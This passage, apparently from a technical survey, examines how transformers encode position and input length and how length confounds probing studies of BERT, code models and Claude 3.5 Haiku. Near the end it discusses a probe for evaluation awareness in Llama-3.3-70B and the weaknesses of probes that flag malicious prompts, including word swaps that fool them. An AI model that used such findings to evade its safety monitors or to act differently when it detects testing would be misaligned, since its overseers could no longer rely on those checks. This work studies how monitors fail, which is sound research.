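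Setting the outlier dimensions to zero made the vectors of unrelated words much less similar in direction and improved results on tasks that compare vectors by angle. On one sentence-similarity benchmark, BERT's best correlation with human ratings rose from 58.6 to 63.1 and RoBERTa's from 56.6 to 60.6. Both models also improved on the six other similarity datasets. Accuracy at deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences rose by about one point. The scores of trained linear classifiers for sentiment changed by at most half a point, presumably because the classifiers had already learned to ignore the outliers.

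Luo and colleagues did not repeat their position probe on the altered vectors. The probe would probably still work with one or two dimensions zeroed, since hundreds of others can also carry position.

### Language models without positional encodings

Causal models can perform nearly as well without positional encodings as with learned ones. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compares models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 1,024-token sequences. Perplexity was 13.10 without any encoding and 13.05 with learned position vectors. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between two tokens, gave the best result, 12.51.

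They then trained a probe on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. Each probe had two layers with a ReLU between them, the function that sets negative values to zero. At the bottom of the model without position encodings, the probe did no better than a random baseline. Within four layers it predicted a token's approximate position, and by the middle layers it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned position vectors. Accuracy dropped in the final layers of all the models, as sentence length also becomes harder to predict in BERT's upper layers.

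The probe was most accurate near the start of a sequence. This suggests that the last token's vector would distinguish lengths better among short inputs than among long ones.

The model also uses token order. Its average loss rose from about 4 to about 11 when Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the one it had to predict. They conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. A bidirectional model lacks this cue because every token attends to the whole input. A RoBERTa-style model they trained without positional encodings had a perplexity of 147.18, compared with about 4 for three versions with encodings.

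Such gaps in perplexity depend on how many tokens are masked in training. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) trained BERT-style models on an artificial language whose true word probabilities they could calculate. With one masked token per sentence, a model without position encodings did about as well as one with them. As more tokens were masked, the model without them fell behind, and its predictions matched the probabilities calculated from the context words without their order. The model therefore did not reconstruct word order from the words themselves. This leaves open whether it represented sentence length, which doesn't depend on word order.

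### The variance of attention output

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that a causal transformer holds position information before training. They fed random vectors instead of text to an untrained model without positional encodings, then trained a two-layer ReLU probe to predict each vector's position. Always guessing the middle of a 512-token sequence gives an average error of 128 positions. The probe's error was smaller, and it fell as they added layers to the model.

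Their explanation starts with the first attention layer, which has 12 heads and acts on vectors with $d = 768$ dimensions. Every weight is drawn at random with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$.

1. Layer normalisation gives the entries of each input vector a variance of about 1.
2. The model multiplies these vectors by random matrices to get queries and keys. The resulting attention scores have a variance of $d^2\sigma^4/12 \approx 0.0079$, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. All the scores are close to zero, so softmax turns them into nearly equal weights. The token at position $m$ gives a weight of about $1/m$ to itself and to each token before it.
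3. Each entry of a value vector is a sum of $d$ random terms, so it has a variance of $d\sigma^2 \approx 0.307$. Averaging $m$ independent value vectors divides this by $m$.
4. A final random matrix multiplies the variance by $d\sigma^2$ again. The attention output $o_m$ therefore has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_m) = \frac{d^2\sigma^4}{m} \approx \frac{0.0944}{m}$$

in each dimension.

This is the same cancellation that shrinks the norm of averaged word vectors, with the number of preceding tokens in place of sentence length. The layer then adds $o_m$ to the input vector, which has a variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.0004$.

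| Position $m$ | Variance of attention output | Variance after adding the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 0.0948 |
| 10 | 0.0094 | 0.0098 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 512 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |

The output's variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 511 and 512. Chi and colleagues use this flattening to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probes were less accurate for later tokens.

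Chi and colleagues point out that some of the signal survives in individual dimensions after the next layer normalisation, even though normalisation gives every vector the same overall variance. The random matrices happen to give some dimensions of $o_m$ more variance than others, by about 7% for matrices of this size. At early positions $o_m$ dominates the sum, so the vector shows these differences. Beyond about position 236 the input dominates, and its variance is the same in every dimension. The pattern of variance across dimensions therefore still changes with position after normalisation.

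They also trained a model without positional encodings on web text. In its lowest layer, attention remained nearly even and the variance still fell with position, but the higher layers did not match the theory. The derivation therefore describes an untrained network and the lowest layer of a trained one well.

#### From position to length

In a bidirectional model, every token averages over all $L$ tokens of the input. Chi and colleagues give the variance there as

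$$\frac{d^2\sigma^4}{L}$$

at every position, and conclude that BERT can't use differences in variance to tell positions apart.

The same formula gives a variance that is equal across positions but falls as the input gets longer, from 0.0094 for 10 tokens to 0.0009 for 100. Any single token's attention output, including the summary token's, should therefore contain some information about the input's length. Chi and colleagues do not discuss this inference or probe a bidirectional model for length, and layer normalisation would again remove the overall difference in size.

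### Similarity between nearby vectors

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed another source of position information. The attention outputs at positions 10 and 11 average almost the same vectors, while those at 10 and 40 have much less in common. With even attention and value vectors that are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine of the angle between the outputs at positions $m$ and $n$ is

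$$\cos(o_m, o_n) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} \qquad (m < n).$$

This gives 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for 10 and 20, and 0.50 for 10 and 40. Rescaling the vectors changes their variance but not the angle between them.

To measure this pattern, Zuo and colleagues took pairs of earlier tokens and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the nearer token had the more similar vector. A score of 0.5 means no pattern. They used small six-layer models without position encodings, trained on digit-string tasks such as addition and reversal. Before training, the score was about 0.5 for the input vectors and at least 0.97 after one layer. After training, it was between 0.76 and 0.85 in the top layer, depending on the task.

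When they scored variance the same way, the trained models' top-layer results ranged from 0.43 to 0.85, so variance was a less reliable guide to order. They also trained probes with several hidden layers to predict a token's position from its vector, the variance of that vector, or the vector's similarity to the one at the last position. Similarity gave the best predictions in almost every layer.

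In untrained models, the probe that received whole vectors did worst. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that a probe can read position from an untrained model. The amount of data may explain the difference. Chi and colleagues trained their probe on 5,000 batches of 32 sequences, while Zuo and colleagues used 1,600 training samples and tested on digits absent from those samples.

In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that causal attention makes queries in the second layer match nearby keys better than distant ones, much as a positional encoding would, even in a network with no learned weights. They also proved that this pattern survives normalisation. They found the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without positional encodings, where the learned weights made it stronger.

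Similarity can help the network because attention compares vectors from different positions. A length probe receives only one vector, so it benefits only if a later layer encodes those comparisons in that vector. The pattern is also specific to causal attention. Zuo and colleagues found no trace of it in a bidirectional model, so it can't explain why probes can predict length from BERT's vectors.

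### What a linear probe can read of length

The probes that recovered position from models without positional encodings all had hidden layers. The code length probes are linear, so they can't use information carried only by variance.

Suppose that the vectors $h$ for every length have the same mean $\mu$ and that only their spread depends on length. If $\ell_y$ is a linear probe's loss when the correct bin is $y$, training minimises the average of $\ell_y(Wh+b)$. The usual loss is a convex function of the scores, so its average is at least as large as its value at the average scores:

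$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_y(Wh+b)\right] \;\ge\; \ell_y(W\mu+b).$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every input the same scores, $W\mu + b$. A probe that ignores the vector can therefore do at least as well as any linear probe that uses it, and the best constant probe outputs each bin's frequency. A hand-picked threshold could beat guessing slightly, because short inputs produce more extreme values, but ordinary training wouldn't optimize for it.

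A ReLU probe avoids this problem because it can add $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_i)$ to get $|h_i|$. The sum of $|h_i|$ over all dimensions is a good measure of the vector's size.

A linear probe can predict length only if the average vector changes as the input gets longer. The studies above don't test what causes this change, but the architecture suggests several possible causes.

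#### Fixed tokens that become diluted

Let $k$ be the number of special tokens that the model adds to every input (two in BERT), $f$ the average of their value vectors and $\mu$ the average value vector of ordinary tokens. With even attention over $L$ tokens in total, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[o] = \mu + \frac{k}{L}(f - \mu).$$

As the input grows, the output moves along a straight line from $f$ towards $\mu$, and a linear probe can measure how far it has moved. Two special tokens make up 29% of the average for a five-token sentence and 7% for a 28-token one. For code, their share is 3.8% at 50 tokens, 2.0% at 100 and 1.0% at 200. The signal separating neighbouring code-length bins therefore weakens quickly, faster than the random scatter, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

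The same thing happens in a causal model that starts every input with a fixed token, whose share at position $m$ is about $1/m$. The experiment with random vectors had no such token, so a linear probe might recover more from a real untrained model than the variance formula suggests.

Trained models rarely spread attention evenly. Many heads in decoder-only models direct most of it to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If a head weights the start token $A$ times as heavily as each other token, its share is

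$$\frac{A}{A + L - 1}.$$

With $A = 1$, the first token's share of attention is $1/L$, which falls from 2% at 50 tokens to 0.5% at 200. With $A = 100$, it falls from 67% to 33%, a far larger change. A moderate sink could therefore make long inputs easier to tell apart by length. An extreme sink would make length hard to detect again, because the share would stay near 100%. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports a head in Qwen-2.5-3B that gives the first token 99% of its attention on average.

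#### The average of the position vectors

Models with learned position vectors have a more direct signal. They add the vector $p_i$ to the subtoken at position $i$ before computing the value vectors, so an even average over the input includes

$$\bar p(L) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i.$$

This term depends only on $L$ and is the same for every input of that length. Suppose that some weighted sum of a position vector's entries equals the position, so that $w \cdot p_i = i$. Then

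$$w \cdot \bar p(L) = \frac{1 + 2 + \dots + L}{L} = \frac{L+1}{2},$$

and the probe only has to double the result and subtract one. Unlike the share of special tokens, this signal doesn't flatten as the input grows.

The position vectors don't have to be trained for this to work. Random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent if there are fewer of them than dimensions, and then some $w$ satisfies $w \cdot p_i = i$ for every position $i$. BERT has 512 positions and 768 dimensions, and SentLen sentences use only a few dozen positions. This may largely explain why a linear probe can find sentence length in an untrained BERT, although the words add noise and nobody has measured how much each signal contributes.

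Training can make the length signal cleaner. The special token at the end of the input always has the same content, and its position is the input's length. An attention head through which the summary token attends mainly to this end token would copy that position with little interference from the words.

#### Layer normalisation

Normalisation removes differences in overall size, but for the summary token it can also convert them into something linear. The token's starting vector $x$ is the same for every input. In the untrained bidirectional case, the vector after attention and normalisation is roughly

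$$\frac{x + o}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + d^2\sigma^4/L}}.$$

The attention output $o$ averages to zero over many inputs, while the denominator shrinks as $L$ grows, so the fixed part $x$ makes up more of the result. With the same $d$ and $\sigma$ as before, the typical size of the entries of $x$ after division rises from 0.20 at 10 tokens to 0.55 at 100, relative to a standard deviation of 1 for the whole vector's entries. The mean of the result therefore depends on length, and a linear probe can recover length along the direction of $x$.

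BERT normalises its input vectors before the first layer, which makes them much larger than the attention output. The same calculation then gives a rise from 0.995 to 0.9995. A linear probe can amplify such a small change if it is consistent, but repeated and related words in real text would obscure it.

### How rotary encodings change the picture

With rotary encodings, information about length can't come from the average of the position vectors. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that rotary encodings and ALiBi affect only the comparison between queries and keys. They add no positional information to the value vectors, which attention averages.

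In theory, rotary attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. Ruscio and colleagues tested this in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They predicted each head's scores from distance alone, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added absolute position. The improvement in $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was between 0.25 and 0.31 for the first five tokens. It was about a quarter as large for the next seven, and small beyond the first 25. In Llama, the improvement was about as large on random tokens as on ordinary text, so content was not the source.

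They trace the effect partly to the causal mask, the rule that stops tokens from drawing on later ones. Softmax divides by a sum with one term per visible token, and this sum changes quickly at the start of a text and slowly later. When they removed the mask, only 9% to 35% of the effect remained. They attribute this remainder to position information already in the vectors, some of which comes from the start token. These percentages are approximate, because removing the mask from a model trained with one also changes its behavior in other ways.

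Kim and colleagues also found that attention scores with rotary embeddings depend on more than the distance between tokens. In their simulations, this happened only with a causal mask. In Llama-3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen3, scores deviated from a purely distance-based pattern by up to about 1 point in either direction, on a typical range of −10 to 10.

Both studies measured attention scores, so they don't show how accurately a probe could predict length from the last token of a 200-token method. But the position signal a rotary model gets from its architecture is strongest over the first few dozen tokens, whereas GPT-2 adds a distinct vector at each of its 1,024 positions. If a probe predicted the length of long methods poorly from an untrained rotary model but well from the trained one, that would be stronger evidence of learning than an equally good score from GPT-2.

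### What gives length away at each readout point

With learned position vectors, a simple control is to start numbering the positions at 51 instead of 1. The text and its length stay the same, so a probe that detects length without using the position vectors should predict the same length. A probe that uses the last token's position would overestimate the length by 50 tokens, which is one bin in the code task. A probe that uses the average position would overestimate it by 100 tokens, or two bins, because the length is about twice the average position.

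Renumbering has no effect on a rotary model, because the distances between tokens stay the same. Changing the start token is a better test for these models. When Ruscio and colleagues moved it to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, the attention sink moved with it, and when they replaced it with an uncommon word, the sink at that position became much weaker. If a length probe's accuracy fell sharply after such a replacement, the probe was probably relying on the start token's share of attention. The replacement also disrupts the model in other ways, so one would have to check that probes for unrelated properties still work.

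*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that vectors averaged over all tokens crowd together mainly because the text covers different meanings, and less because it is long. Long inputs usually contain more varied material, so a length probe may be detecting variety instead. Repeating a passage separates length from variety, because it makes the input longer without adding new meanings.

A probe can infer length from vocabulary at any readout point. Lasri and colleagues cite evidence that how often a word occurs depends on sentence length, which lets models recover some position information even from shuffled text. Random tokens remove this clue, so they are useful to add to every control in the table.

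| Readout point | Clues with learned position vectors | Clues with rotary encodings | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of a causal model | The position vector at $L$ | The start token's share of attention, and other effects of the causal mask | Renumber the positions, or replace the start token in a rotary model |
| Summary token of a BERT-style model | The average position vector, the end token's position, the share of special tokens | The share of special tokens | Renumber the positions, and compare with an untrained model |
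| Average over all tokens | The average position vector, the share of special tokens, the crowding of averages | The share of special tokens, the crowding of averages | Leave special tokens out of the average, renumber the positions, and lengthen inputs by repetition |

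## 2023–2026: Other probes that may be reading length

A probe for some other property can read the same traces of length as a length probe. If its classes differ in typical length, it will learn to use those traces because they reduce its training errors.

Suppose a probe has to separate two equally common classes of code snippet. Lengths in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 tokens, around a mean of 80 tokens in one class and 120 in the other. The best rule based on length alone has its cut-off at 100 tokens, half a standard deviation from either mean. Its accuracy is

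$$\Phi\left(\frac{100-80}{40}\right) = \Phi(0.5) \approx 69\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve below the point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. A probe that scores 75% on this task is 25 points above the majority baseline but only six points above a token counter.

The shortcut works even with a rough estimate of length. If the probe's estimate has an error of 25 tokens, about the figure derived above for CodeBERT in 2021, the spread grows from 40 to 47 tokens and accuracy falls only from 69% to 66%.

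### How closely complexity follows size

Cyclomatic complexity is the most important case for code. It is the number of branching points in a method, such as `if` and `while`, plus one. Branches take up space, so long methods tend to be complex, but researchers disagree about how strong the relationship is.

*Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 33 earlier studies. Most reported an $R^2$ above 0.5 for a linear fit of cyclomatic complexity to the number of lines. For individual subroutines, the figures ranged from 0.51 to 0.96. Many researchers had concluded that complexity was redundant given the line count.

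Landman and colleagues found an $R^2$ between lines of code and complexity of only 0.40 across their 17.6 million Java methods and 0.44 across their 6.3 million C functions (corrected to 0.43 in a 2017 *Corrigendum*). They attribute many of the higher figures to aggregation. When they added up lines and complexity over all the methods in each file, the Java figure rose to 0.73, because files with more methods have more of both. One 1984 study found no correlation across 517 pieces of Fortran code, but reported an $R^2$ of 0.94 for the averages of five groups sorted by size.

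Leaving out the longest 1% of Java methods raises the figure from 0.40 to 0.59. Complexity varies more as methods get longer, and a 100-line Java method can have a complexity anywhere from 1 to about 40. The rank correlation, which measures only whether longer methods tend to be more complex, is 0.80 for Java and 0.83 for C.

Landman and colleagues conclude that complexity is not redundant. Shape of Code, a software engineering blog, argued the opposite in 2023, that complexity predicts the outcomes of interest no better than a line count does. Length can confound a probe whichever side is right. An $R^2$ of 0.40 is a correlation of 0.63, which is higher than the 0.45 correlation between length and class in the invented example.

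### What length alone might score

These figures give a rough idea of how well a length-only classifier would do on the complexity task in *INSPECT*, which has ten equally common classes. Suppose that mean length rises by the same step $\Delta$ from each class to the next, and that lengths within each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The classifier picks the class whose mean length is nearest. It gets a share $\Phi(\Delta/2s)$ of the two end classes right and $2\Phi(\Delta/2s) - 1$ of the eight classes in between. Averaged over the ten classes, its accuracy is

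$$1.8\,\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right) - 0.8.$$

The ten class means have a variance of $8.25\Delta^2$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{8.25\Delta^2}{8.25\Delta^2 + s^2}.$$

Solving for $\Delta/s$ turns each published $R^2$ into an expected accuracy.

| $R^2$ | Source of the figure | Expected accuracy from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | All Java methods, Landman and colleagues | 20% |
| 0.59 | Java methods without the longest 1%, Landman and colleagues | 25% |
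| 0.77 | C functions in the Linux kernel, 2014 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 26 Fortran subroutines, 1979 | 46% |

The best complexity score in *INSPECT* is CodeBERT's 39.5%. If the 1979 figure applied, length alone could account for every score in the suite. With the figures from the large Java collection, length alone would score between 20% and 25%, so CodeBERT's vectors must contain information beyond length.

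The estimate is rough because the two sets of methods differ. Karmakar and Robbes left out getters and setters and gave each complexity class an equal share, whereas 65% of the methods in the large Java collection have no branches. Karmakar and Robbes also measured length in tokens instead of lines.

### The argument from PLBART

Karmakar and Robbes took two precautions against the size confound. First, they used exact classes instead of regression. By the calculation above, a length signal that explains 40% of the variance in a regression gives accuracy only about ten points above chance in a ten-class task. Second, they counted distinct operators and variables, so a method with twenty assignments has its assignment operator counted once. They also built versions that counted every occurrence, but dropped them, partly because those counts were more sensitive to code size. Distinct counts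 probably still rise with length, though more slowly.

They then argue from the results that any remaining effect of size is limited. PLBART has one of the best length scores, 86.7%, but the lowest complexity score, 25.1%, so good information about length is not enough for a good complexity score. The results across all nine models don't suggest a link either, with a correlation of about −0.24 between length and complexity scores.

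The complexity probes may still be using length. PLBART's 25.1% complexity accuracy is about what length alone might achieve, so its probe may be using nothing else. Every model in the suite scores at least 75% on length, which is precise enough to estimate complexity from length, so small differences in length accuracy should have little effect on complexity accuracy. CodeBERT's probe could be combining length with structural information or using structure alone.

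The probes' mistakes are also compatible with a length shortcut. On the counting and complexity tasks, Karmakar and Robbes found that the probes recognised class 0 much better than any other, and predicted one low class and one higher class too often. They suggest that the models can detect whether something is present but can't count it. A length-only classifier would make similar mistakes. With an $R^2$ of 0.40, it would get 56% of each end class right but only 11% of the classes in between.

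Karmakar and Robbes add that a larger size effect would mean the models represent structure even less well than the scores suggest. This is a good defence of their main conclusion, that code models struggle with structure, but it doesn't help interpret a middling score such as CodeReviewer's 28.1%, which might reflect some knowledge of control flow or none. A length-only baseline for each task would make such scores much easier to interpret, and it needs only the token counts and labels of methods they have already collected.

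### Length in text embeddings

Length can distort search results even without a probe, because search systems often compare texts by the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, showed this by repeating texts. They fine-tuned MiniLM, a small BERT-style model, on pairs of duplicate questions averaging 14 tokens. They used contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. Then they repeated each question 100 times and averaged the token vectors.

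| Pair of questions | Cosine, original | Cosine, repeated 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| "What is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| "What is natural language processing?" and "what is computational linguistics?" | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Their explanation starts with the summary token, which appears once however often the text is repeated. Suppose that it receives a share $c$ of a token's attention. If position has no effect, repeating the text $m$ times multiplies the combined share of every other word by

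$$\frac{1}{1 - \frac{m-1}{m}\,c}.$$

With $c = 20\%$ and $m = 100$, the factor is 1.25. A dominant word's share rises from 40% to 50%, and a minor word's from 10% to 12.5%. Xiao and colleagues argue that because dominant words gain the most, the other tokens' vectors move towards theirs, and that this shift builds up over the layers.

The calculation is weaker than it looks, because both words gain by the same factor and their ratio stays at four to one. In a single layer, the calculation shows only that the summary token loses influence. The measurements are better evidence. Token vectors within a repeated text became more alike in the fine-tuned model but less alike in the original MiniLM, where the texts also became less alike. The direction of the effect therefore depends on training.

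To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues trained models to treat a text and its repeated copy as a matching pair. Their best model scored 0.259 on a standard retrieval benchmark, compared with 0.251 for the best competing method.

In 2024, researchers described a related problem, length-induced embedding collapse, in which the vectors of ordinary long documents crowd together and become hard to distinguish. They explain it by treating attention as a low-pass filter, which smooths out differences and keeps the average. The smoothing gets stronger as the text gets longer, and each layer repeats it. They propose changing the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly attention is spread.

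*Pooling and Semantic Shift* offers a different explanation, based on variety of content. Take $k$ sentence vectors of norm 1 whose average cosine distance from one another is $D$. The average cosine distance between these sentences and their pooled vector is

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,D}.$$

If all the sentences mean the same thing, $D$ is zero and adding more has no effect. With $D = 0.5$, the distance is 0.13 for two sentences, 0.26 for ten and 0.29 for a hundred. Ten closely related sentences with $D = 0.1$ give a distance of only 0.05. Beyond about ten sentences, the distance therefore depends far more on how varied the sentences are than on how many there are.

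An experiment with real embeddings supports this. Each text had ten sentences, which were consecutive in the scientific corpus, taken from non-adjacent places or chosen at random. The more varied the sentences were, the further the text's vector was from the sentences' vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

The repeated questions are hard to explain this way, because their cosines rose without any added variety. But they were far longer than any text the model was fine-tuned on, so the result may not apply to ordinary documents.

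### Surface cues in probes of large language models

Recent probes of large language models try to detect properties such as the quality of an essay or the harmfulness of a prompt. Their controls for length and other surface cues vary widely.

Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained linear probes to grade student essays from the last token's vectors, with a separate probe for each attention head. They tested the probes on essays about a topic left out of training. The best average agreement with human graders was 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used the test essays to choose the best head, out of 1,024 for Llama-2, and they caution that the comparison doesn't show their method is better.

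Longer essays usually get higher grades, and length is easy to read from the last token. Testing on a new topic doesn't remove this shortcut, because longer essays probably get higher grades there too. Comparing the probes with a baseline that predicts grades from word count would show how much they add.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) included a length-only baseline in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that separates test prompts from real use. They gave the model pairs of texts, such as the same question about being evaluated followed by opposite answers, and took the difference between the average vectors. The two texts in such a pair have the same length, so the direction can't simply reflect length differences in the training data.

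On a separate set of prompts, the probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.816. Prompt length scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and random directions 0.517. If lengths were normally distributed, 0.584 would correspond to a gap of 0.3 standard deviations between the classes, compared with a full standard deviation in the invented example. Length therefore explains little of this probe's success.

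Other cues may contribute. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, while those it classified as real use were slightly shorter. A probe trained on truthful statements instead of evaluation prompts scored 0.795 on the same data, so the signal may not be specific to evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues also used these prompts to pick the best of 80 layers, which probably raises both probes' scores a little.

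#### Probes for malicious prompts

The most thorough test of surface cues is *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on the last token's vector to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. They recognised 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from two other datasets, but correctly classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts.

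These low scores may understate what the probes learned. Each test set contained only one class, so a badly placed cut-off could produce a score near zero even if the probe ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones. A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off, such as the area under the ROC curve, would show whether the probe ranked them correctly.

Three further experiments point to surface cues:

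- A naive Bayes classifier that saw only words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, and usually over 95%.
- Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. After GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.
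- On harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical instruction phrasing and trigger words, but the experiments don't isolate length. The word replacements kept both length and phrasing, while paraphrasing can change both, so either could have contributed to the false alarms. A length-only baseline, or paraphrases of the same length, would help separate the two effects.

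The failures also don't show that the models lack information about harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The training data did little to make the probes use this information, since phrasing and vocabulary were enough to separate the classes. Probes on the output of a model's first layer already scored 94% to 98% on the original datasets.

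### Remedies and their weaknesses

**Length-matched samples.** The most direct remedy is to pair each example with one of the same length from the other class. Conneau and colleagues did something similar when they chose sentences whose length and tree depth were uncorrelated. Matching discards data, however. In the invented example, at most 62% of the snippets in each class could be paired, and the remaining sample would contain unusually long members of one class and unusually short members of the other. For code complexity, the smaller sample is acceptable because *INSPECT* needs only 10,000 of 8 million methods, but a very short method with nine branches is hardly typical code.

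A probe can still use length to separate two classes whose average lengths match. If both classes average 100 tokens, with standard deviations of 20 and 40, a single length cut-off achieves 58% accuracy. A probe with a hidden layer can reach 66%, because it can separate medium lengths from extreme ones. The unit of length also matters, because methods matched on lexer tokens can still differ in subtokens.

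A **length-only baseline** is the easiest remedy and discards no data. However, it measures how well length could predict the label, which may differ from what the probe uses. In the invented example, a probe with 75% accuracy might combine length with a little content, or it might rely on content entirely. The baseline can also be too weak unless it measures length in several units and allows for nonlinear relationships. A word-count classifier like the naive Bayes model would also cover vocabulary.

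**Regressing length out.** Here the researcher fits a straight line that predicts each entry $h_i$ of the vector from the length $L$, and trains the probe on what is left:

$$h_i' = h_i - (a_i + b_i L).$$

This removes only the linear part of the relationship. The share of attention that goes to special tokens falls roughly as $1/L$, so a linear correction would leave some of that signal behind. Correcting the labels has the same problem. Shape of Code describes a study in which researchers divided complexity by line count and were surprised that the result still correlated highly with line count. The correlation disappeared under a suitable non-linear correction. Even a good correction leaves complexity more variable in long methods than in short ones. It can also remove too much, because some of what makes a method complex also makes it long.

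A researcher can check whether a probe relies on length by training it on short inputs and testing it on long ones. A probe that relies on length should put nearly all the long inputs in the class that had the longer training examples. Accurate classification is good evidence that the probe uses something else, but failure is ambiguous because the vectors themselves may change for longer texts. Xiao and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model spread its vectors evenly in all directions only for texts of the lengths it had been trained on.

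Reversing the link between length and class avoids most of this problem, because the test inputs can stay within the training range of lengths. If one class averages 80 tokens in training and the other 120, and the test set swaps these averages, a probe that relies only on length falls from 69% accuracy to 31%. For complexity, the test set would contain short methods with many branches and long ones with few. Such methods are uncommon, so a probe might also fail on them because they differ from its training examples in other ways.

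## 2025–2026: Character counts that a language model computes and uses

Controls for confounds can show whether a probe relies on length, but not whether the model does. The clearest case of a model using a character count is line breaking. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width, such as old emails, court rulings and much source code.

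One of their examples has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", in the American spelling. The line has 42 characters, and a space plus the word would bring it to 51, so a line break should come first. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

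A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only subtoken IDs. To place a line break correctly, it needs the number of characters since the last break, the maximum line width and the length of the next word, none of which appears in the input.

The line width is also uncertain, because the first line of the example has 49 characters and would have had 53 with one more word. The limit could therefore be anything from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would fit if it were 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines such evidence from several lines. But when they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

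### A count that lies on a curve

A linear regression on Haiku's vectors after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) predicts the number of characters since the last line break with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model represents the count along a single straight line in vector space.

The high $R^2$ also hides an error that matters for the task. If every count from 1 to 150 were equally common, the counts would have a standard deviation of 43, and the typical error would be

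$$43 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.985} \approx 5$$

characters. A set of 150 logistic probes, one for each possible count, likewise had a root-mean-square error of 5. The choice between "aluminum" and a line break turns on a single character.

To find the shape of the representation, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 vectors for each count, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. Within that six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

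They also used a sparse dictionary, which breaks a model's vectors into millions of simpler components called features. Ten features cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two or three are active at most counts. The ranges widen as the count grows, which makes large counts harder to tell apart.

A linear probe can work well on such a curve because it only needs a weighted sum that rises steadily with the count. On a helix, the height rises this way, so the probe can ignore the rotation. But the rotation is useful to the model, which has to compare the count with the line width.

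If the count $c$ and the width $w$ each lay along a single direction, the dot product that attention uses to compare them would be proportional to $cw$. A count of 42 with a width of 50 gives 2,100, and a count of 45 with a width of 47 gives 2,115. The products are almost equal, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 2 in the second. Suppose instead that each number $n$ lies on a circle at the angle $2\pi n/T$. A linear map can rotate the counts forward by a fixed offset $\varepsilon$, and the dot product becomes

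$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(w - c - \varepsilon)}{T}\right),$$

which is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width.

A single circle gives a broad peak: with $T = 155$, the cosine is still 0.95 when the count is 8 characters away from the best match. More dimensions allow higher-frequency waves that sharpen the peak, and a combination of such waves describes Haiku's curve nearly as well as PCA does.

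A curve also fits 150 distinguishable points into less space than a straight line, which would require some vectors to be far longer than others. Layer normalisation would then push the points on the line back together.

### From subtoken lengths to a line break

The vectors that enter Haiku's first layer reflect how many characters each subtoken has. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a running count. This is difficult because attention averages vectors instead of adding them.

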